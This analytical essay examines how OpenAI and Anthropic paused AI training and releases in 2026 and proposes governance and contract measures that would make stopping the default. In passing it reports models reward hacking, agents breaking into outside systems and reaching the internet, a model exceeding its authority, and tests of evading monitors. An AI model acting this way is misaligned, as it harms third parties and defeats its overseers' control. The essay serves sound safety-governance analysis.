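The April freeze and the security work came before the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Staff had noticed for themselves that their checks were falling behind. During the freeze, they flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults and reinstated them only after repairs. In February, Anthropic had also discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. These examples count against the idea that labs stop only after public embarrassment. However, Anthropic described them only after the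 July incidents, when it had an interest in appearing careful.

The final row combines two disclosures. On 26 October Anthropic's prospectus revealed that the company had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. In November Amodei publicised a six-week delay as a safety measure. Tech Trenches treats the two delays as one. Anthropic's holds on releasing new models and on using them in research also date from November.

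Stopping theft protects the public from people who would misuse a stolen model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset. A delay that protected only the public would therefore be stronger evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up money for safety.

Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The account suits his argument because it presents Meta as able to slow down on its own when necessary.

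### What the companies had promised

OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra are the most clearly based on a published commitment. The company's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards during development when a model reaches the Critical level, and Axios reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until those safeguards were in place.

The framework probably did not require the earlier two-week pause. If the pause began when OpenAI shut down its training service on 20 July, it ended before the company concluded, on the evening of 6 August, that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, at the lower "High" level.

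OpenAI instead says the two-week pause carried out a general commitment to slow or stop work that poses an unacceptable safety risk. Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if models' abilities outstripped safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Managers decide when such a broad commitment applies, so in practice the pause was their choice. The September pause also looks like management's choice, since it followed an incident rather than a capability rating.

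The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have adequate safeguards before releasing a Critical model, and a model that exceeds its authority is harder to make safe. If OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Astra as Critical, the framework may have ruled out releasing it in that state. Managers could also have cancelled it without consulting the framework.

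All of Anthropic's pauses appear to have been its managers' choice. In its August post, Anthropic cited neither of the two situations in which its current policy requires a delay. The policy's safety goals did not require a pause either, since Anthropic explicitly calls them "no hard commitments", as Williams and Freund note.

In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its latest report were followed. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's slowdown and wrote in its headline that OpenAI had blinked first. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that some of its higher-risk training had been on hold at the time, so the two labs' behavior was more similar than it had appeared.

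### A result that OpenAI could not settle

OpenAI's decision about Astra on 7 August is the closest match to the problem facing the invented lab at the start. The tests had not shown that the model was Critical, but OpenAI could not rule this out, so it stopped any Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. It reached its conclusion within days of running the tests and published it the next day.

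Further tests supported OpenAI's caution, and on 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls. It acted on a serious possibility that the model was Critical, whereas the engineers before the Challenger launch had to prove that the seals would fail.

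OpenAI had some advantages that the invented lab lacked. Axios described the timing of Astra's release as unclear, so OpenAI had no public launch date to miss. The company could also stop the riskiest work while the rest continued. And its framework already covered both the danger and the response to it, which made the argument for stopping much easier than it had been for testers who felt the GPT-4o update was slightly off.

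OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. It announced the rating and its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient in the same post, then began the release two days later. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. In tests with known tricks for getting round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also relied on separate monitoring to catch requests that the model accepted. Like Anthropic with its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, OpenAI met a demanding requirement with weeks or months of work. Neither case shows what a lab would do if meeting its requirement took years.

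OpenAI adopted a similar approach for individual training runs. Monitoring software now checks a model's actions and reasoning and sends serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The run therefore stops by default if they can't decide. The rule covers suspected breaches of critical security boundaries, so it would not settle a dispute about whether a finished model is safe to launch.

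### Where the computing power went

OpenAI has published figures on how much compute it shifted to other uses when it restricted Astra. In the week after 7 August, it allocated 59% fewer chips to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models and 17% more to other models. The increase offset about 85% of the reduction.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in this type of training, and that the total fell by only about 2%. If the replacement work was as valuable as the original, OpenAI recovered about 85% of the cost. The most favourable rate in the earlier estimates for Anthropic was 80%.

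But the replacement work may have been less valuable, since researchers had presumably preferred to use those chips for Astra. The comparison also starts after the July shutdown, when reinforcement learning had already fallen sharply. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the remaining Astra-class training was for testing new security measures. The figures therefore measure the effect of restricting one model, not the full effect of OpenAI's response to the break-in. A pause on all of OpenAI's most capable models, like the one in September, would leave fewer good uses for the chips.

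The same figures show that a narrow pause may not slow a lab down much. OpenAI's researchers moved to other training and experiments, some of which could help make future models more capable. This made the August restrictions cheaper, but it also meant they did not reduce total training by much.

OpenAI says that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not quantified them. Experts estimated that investigating the break-in used $4 million to $15 million of compute, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new monitoring will cost money for much longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. Managers could later cut that cost without announcing that they had weakened a safeguard.

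### How the pauses ended

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, ten days after saying it needed more evidence of alignment before proceeding. It said it restarted the run because its new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not publish what test result would have kept the run on hold. Some smaller experimental runs were still paused on 1 September.

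About three weeks after the restart, another agent in training reached the internet. The agent may not have been part of the same run, but the incident suggests that OpenAI had set its standard for resuming frontier training too low, or had not properly checked that it met the standard. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had removed some of the connections a model might use to get online, but it kept others for routine tasks such as recording results.

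During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, then resumed training on 1 October without internet access. It intends to keep frontier training offline until it judges its safeguards adequate.

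This restart was better than the one in August because OpenAI tried to break its own defences before resuming and removed the source of the danger instead of relying only on monitoring. Its agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors. But OpenAI still decides for itself when the offline rule can end, and the pressure to end it could grow if training offline produces less useful models.

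Outsiders learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). When a company announces a restart only afterwards, outsiders cannot object while it is still deciding.

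OpenAI and Anthropic have both left the decision to resume with people who stand to lose from waiting. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. At Anthropic, Amodei will judge whether pretraining can restart in January 2027.

### Launches and revenue during the pauses

The pauses mostly affected future models, so the companies could keep launching those they had already trained. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its pauses, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, while some of its smaller training runs were still on hold. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reasonably argues in the companies' defence that halting a finished model makes little sense unless someone finds a new problem with it. It also argues that neither company fully paused and that both stopped only the parts of their work they could not trust.

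The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two broadest pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, together 25 of the 73 days between the July shutdown and the October restart. Losing that much time on its most advanced training is meaningful for a company whose closest rivals are only a few months behind. But neither pause lasted long enough to test whether a lab would keep waiting while a competitor overtook it.

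Anthropic's revenue kept rising in the third quarter, though more slowly than before, and The Indian Express (2026) reports that revenue from each of its five largest customers reached a record. This shows that Anthropic could afford the pauses, but it may still lose money from them, because any loss from delayed training would appear only when the next model came out late. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

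The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the strongest case, because OpenAI gave up a release planned for the following month while preparing to sell shares to the public. The reported reason was a fault in the model itself, so OpenAI wasn't only responding to a break-in that journalists already knew about. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had started releasing only weeks earlier. A company whose main product was a year old might have found it much harder to cancel a release over the same test result.

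### Commercial reasons to stop

Stopping may sometimes have been the more profitable choice. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. If OpenAI had continued the same work and caused a second break-in, it would have had a harder time arguing in court that the damage was an accident. Customers who give agents access to their own systems also need to trust the agents to stay within their limits.

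Both companies were preparing to list their shares, which made scandals more damaging but also increased the pressure to show growth. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that they responded differently when they launched new models in September. OpenAI warned users that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, whose customers had complained about needless refusals, promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Some of those interventions were probably unnecessary, so reducing them didn't necessarily make the model more dangerous. Still, the contrast shows that wanting to please investors can lead companies to different approaches to safety.

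The threat of regulation gave the companies another reason to stop. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and in October the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information, partly about the safety of its products. A company that pauses voluntarily can argue that it doesn't need strict new rules. The threat from the White House was weaker, since President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

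The timing of the announcements suggests that the companies did not pause mainly to impress customers or regulators, because they would probably have told them sooner. OpenAI revealed the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, although staff had mentioned a slowdown at a conference earlier that month. Anthropic said nothing about pausing its higher-risk training until most of it had resumed.

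Researchers' own worries may have mattered more. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" because the problem seemed more widespread than researchers had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the amount of engineering work both companies did during the pauses. It also suggests staff may accept a pause when they can see the reason for it.

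These motives would have been weaker if nothing had gone wrong yet. When a model might cause a catastrophe next year, there are no victims who can sue, and customers may notice only that the model is late. The July pauses also don't test Karnofsky's fear of looking alarmist, because both companies could point to real break-ins.

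## Measures that would make stopping the default

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paused work only after something had gone wrong. A lab could instead arrange for work to stop unless someone decides to continue it, or make the losses from stopping small enough that someone is willing to order it.

### Launch dates that lapse

A lab could make each launch date lapse unless a named executive signs an approval after reading the evaluators' final report. This would have prevented the launch on the 1st in the hypothetical lab described at the start.

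Requiring the chief executive to sign before a launch takes little effort, and it means that a launch date set before the evidence existed carries much less weight. The rule prevents a launch that nobody decided on. But customers would still be expecting the model, and an executive under pressure could sign within a minute, so a hasty decision to launch would still be possible. Requiring her to list any unresolved objections above the signature would help a little, because investigators could later see what she knew.

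No frontier lab is known to have adopted lapsing dates. OpenAI comes closest, since it requires a safety review before a model advances to internal use or release. It also introduced a mandatory alignment test for Astra before wider internal use, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A required review works well only if the date moves when reviewers need more time, and the date for GPT-4o did not move.

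### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning, which they would allow to start or continue only with a documented safety argument. The procedure has four steps, as described by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
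2. A colleague from outside the team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

Several reviewers with veto power catch more problems than one. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a flaw, all three will miss it only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). But false alarms also add up. If each reviewer wrongly blocked 5% of safe runs, the three together would block about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Real reviewers are less independent, because they read the same document and work for the same company. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't held at only one level of management.

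The guidelines also include a true default to stop, in which software pauses the run if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time. The 30-minute rule from August, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also describes, relied on staff to pause the work. The automatic pause works even if everyone is asleep. However, acknowledging an alert is easier than resolving it, so a tired engineer could click a button and let the run continue.

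Safety cases mainly reduce the pressure to use reserved compute. Idle chips cost as much as before, but the people who want to use them must first argue that doing so is safe. Reviewers still own shares, and labs still fear their rivals. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they would not have delayed either GPT-4o launch.

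A safety case can become a formality if the people preparing it assume the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, the year after its safety case was finished. An official review found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. NASA's managers had made a similar assumption about the shuttle's seals. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible precaution against such assumptions, provided its author doesn't depend on the training team for promotion.

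OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and said its new requirements were slowing releases.

### Why a safety pause is probably not force majeure

Approval rules don't change the bills a lab has to pay. A lab that pauses voluntarily probably can't escape them through a *force majeure* clause, because such clauses cover only events outside a party's control.

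A pause that the lab chose would probably not qualify. A lab's main promise under a take-or-pay contract is to pay, and a pause doesn't prevent payment. A supplier could also argue that the lab foresaw the pause, since Anthropic, for example, warns of pauses in its prospectus.

New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the operator of a roller-skating rink could no longer get the liability insurance that its lease required. The state's highest court refused to excuse it, because the clause did not cover the loss of insurance and the operator could have planned for the problem when it signed. A lab that wants to be excused from its obligations during a safety pause should therefore have the contract list safety pauses as grounds for relief.

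A legal order gives a lab a better excuse for not fulfilling a contract. Many force majeure clauses list government action, and American contract law often excuses a party that cannot perform because it must obey a government order. If a customer had sued over the loss of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could have cited the Commerce Department's letter.

Even then, a lab is excused only from the contractual duties that the order prevents it from performing. An order to stop training would not prevent a lab from paying its cloud provider, so the lab might still owe its largest bill. A lab that led regulators to issue the order by breaking the law would also have a weaker defence.

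### A sample pause clause

A lab could negotiate a right to suspend part of a compute contract. In plain words, the clause might read:

> If the Lab's safety committee certifies in writing that it cannot rule out serious danger from a model in training, the Lab may hand back the capacity reserved for that model, on two days' notice, for up to 30 days a year. During that time the Lab pays 40% of the usual fee, and the Supplier may rent the capacity to others. The Lab may not continue the paused work elsewhere.

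Anthropic's full fee under its contract with SpaceXAI is about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic paused for two weeks and left all the chips idle, it would pay about $1.55 billion for them without this clause. With the clause, it would pay the full fee for the two days of notice ($0.22 billion) and 40% of the fee for the other 12 days ($0.53 billion), or $0.75 billion in total.

Anthropic wouldn't always want to use the clause. After the notice period, it would do better to keep any chips whose other uses were worth more than 60% of the fee. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, it offset about 85% of the reduction by moving chips to other models, so a lab would have little need for the clause in a pause that narrow. The clause would matter most in a broad pause that left little useful work for the chips.

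The supplier would want a premium in return. If it expected one such pause a year and could not find another customer at two days' notice, it would lose about $0.8 billion, or roughly 2% of the annual fee. The clause's main advantage is that the lab would pay this premium every year of the contract, whether or not it paused, so most of the cost would no longer depend on what the lab decides on the day.

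A lab with too many chips might be tempted to use the clause by falsely declaring a danger. The written certificate and the ban on continuing elsewhere make this harder, and a supplier might reasonably ask that an outside assessor confirm the certificate.

A right to end a compute contract early helps only in a long pause, because the notice period can last months. SpaceXAI's, for example, is 90 days. A right to resell capacity can work faster, but the most likely buyer at short notice is another frontier lab, which might use the chips for the kind of training the first lab had just stopped. Investors could extend a funding deadline by the length of any certified pause. None of these terms would restore a lab's lead over its competitors.

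None of the exit rights that Anthropic disclosed for its main compute contracts depends on safety. Large contracts are mostly private, though, so a pause clause could exist without outsiders knowing.

### OpenAI's safety committee

A committee with no sales target could find it easier to stop a launch than the executives who scheduled it would. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch under agreements the company reached with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025.

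The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

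The OpenAI committee's authority to halt a release is more direct than any power Anthropic's trust has. OpenAI made the commitment to two state officials, so it would be harder to withdraw than Anthropic's pledge was. The agreements don't mention halting training. The committee might be able to demand a training pause as a safety measure, but nobody has tested this in public.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions. A release can therefore go ahead unless the committee intervenes. If OpenAI needed the committee's written approval for each frontier release, the release couldn't go ahead until the committee gave it.

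The committee can act only on what it knows, like NASA's launch director before the Challenger launch. The September guidelines would help by giving the committee access to safety cases. The committee faces less financial pressure than management but still faces some, since the Foundation held about 26% of the company after the restructuring and the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success. OpenAI has not attributed any of its 2026 pauses to the committee.

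### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices and report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. An evaluator that hopes to sell a lab other services has a reason to judge it leniently, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties.

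Anthropic's later arrangement with METR looks stronger. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but it may ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need its permission to publish.

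OpenAI agreed to host four groups in November, on terms that thezvi argues fall short of Altman's promise. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people and four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against OpenAI's intentions, and whether monitors would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

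The published terms let evaluators investigate and report, not halt anything. A warning is harder to leave unanswered when an outsider who has seen it may later write about it, but a report published after release comes too late to stop the launch. A lab could fix this by requiring the evaluators to confirm, before release, that management has answered every serious concern they raised. The evaluators could then hold up a release until management responded, but management would still decide whether to go ahead.

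### Coordinated pausing and antitrust

Under the measures so far, a lab that stops can still lose ground to rivals that continue. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 to reduce this problem. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would investigate and reduce the danger, then resume work once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

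If it worked, the scheme would greatly reduce competitive pressure, but it would not reduce compute fees. It includes a restart condition, which many pauses lack. Its hardest technical problem is deciding which models are similar enough to pause, because labs keep their methods secret.

Labs also need a common way to measure capability. OpenAI favours a measure based partly on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

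American antitrust law may be a bigger obstacle. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how the risk varies with the form of the pause:

- **A unilateral pause** carries little risk, because a lab that decides alone has made no agreement.
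- **A shared auditor**, hired separately by each lab to run the tests and trigger the pauses, is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one lab's failed test still reduces another lab's output, which looks like coordination.
- **A formal agreement to pause** carries the most risk, since competitors would be promising each other not to supply a product.

The features that make a joint pause credible, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety might not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might treat catastrophic risk differently. But a lab's lawyers would have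 to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss, which the lab could avoid by declining to join the pause.

Commercial pressure could also weaken the shared auditor. Auditing is profitable, so several firms would probably offer it, and labs could choose the most lenient one. Even a single strict auditor might hesitate to trigger a pause if its clients could sue it for lost profits.

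No lab is known to have adopted the scheme. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked for protection for safety work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The simplest solution Felstead considers is a law that requires labs to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

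### Which laws can compel a stop

Most laws written for frontier AI require disclosure. The table shows the main powers as of December 2026.

| Power | Can it stop training? | Can it stop a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express power | Yes, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, but the state can seek fines from a lab that breaks its own safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
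| New York's RAISE Act | No | No, it requires disclosure and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US export controls | Untested | Yes, as with Claude Fable 5 | In force |
| Court injunction sought by a state | Possibly | Possibly | Florida asked for one against OpenAI in September 2026 |

The Commission's power is the clearest, but its fines may be too small to deter a fast-growing lab. The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed roughly $140 million, less than 1% of its third-quarter revenue that year. In 2027 the limit will be at least $1 billion, because Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than $33 billion.

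California's law gives some legal weight to a pause commitment in a lab's published framework, since a lab that breaks its framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. But a lab can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its 2023 pledge as it did.

The bill New York's legislature originally passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers later removed that rule. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which had both passed the legislature by September 2026, concern who may assess AI risks and how auditors should behave. As Lehane describes them, neither would let an assessor halt a model.

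Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to stop ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its guardrails. The order could go further than any of the AI statutes, but a judge would first have to accept his argument, and some commentators think free-speech law prevents such an order.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. In a June 2026 essay he also called for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-funded standards body that would review models up to 30 days before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first. Both men's proposals would reduce the disadvantage of stopping alone,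 because they would also bind a lab's American rivals.

### Abuse and less careful rivals

Whoever can stop a model can also misuse that power. A government could obstruct a company it dislikes, and an executive with a veto could block a colleague's project for reasons unrelated to safety. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends on a trustworthy regulator but says almost nothing about how to get one (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). He also expects the largest labs to write the rules in ways that keep out new competitors. The Fable 5 order makes the worry about government misuse credible, because outsiders could not check the government's evidence.

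A default to stop can also help whichever lab doesn't have one. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, around the time Anthropic was delaying training and holding back its own new models. A national rule would bind both companies, but not Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so a 90-day wait equals at least a quarter of it. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. But the losses could accumulate if the wait applied to every new generation.

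These objections are stronger against some measures than others. If a launch date lapses or an unanswered alert triggers an automatic pause, the delay usually lasts hours or days, and the lab can end it by making a decision. Giving an outside body open-ended power to halt training is much riskier, and the case for it depends on the harm being severe and hard to reverse.

Requiring written reasons and a quick appeal would make the power to halt harder to abuse. Requiring a fresh decision to renew each halt would also help, but the lab could then proceed by default if the regulator missed the deadline. For the most dangerous models, it would be safer to let the halt continue until the lab meets a published restart condition, and to give the lab a right to a prompt ruling on whether it has.
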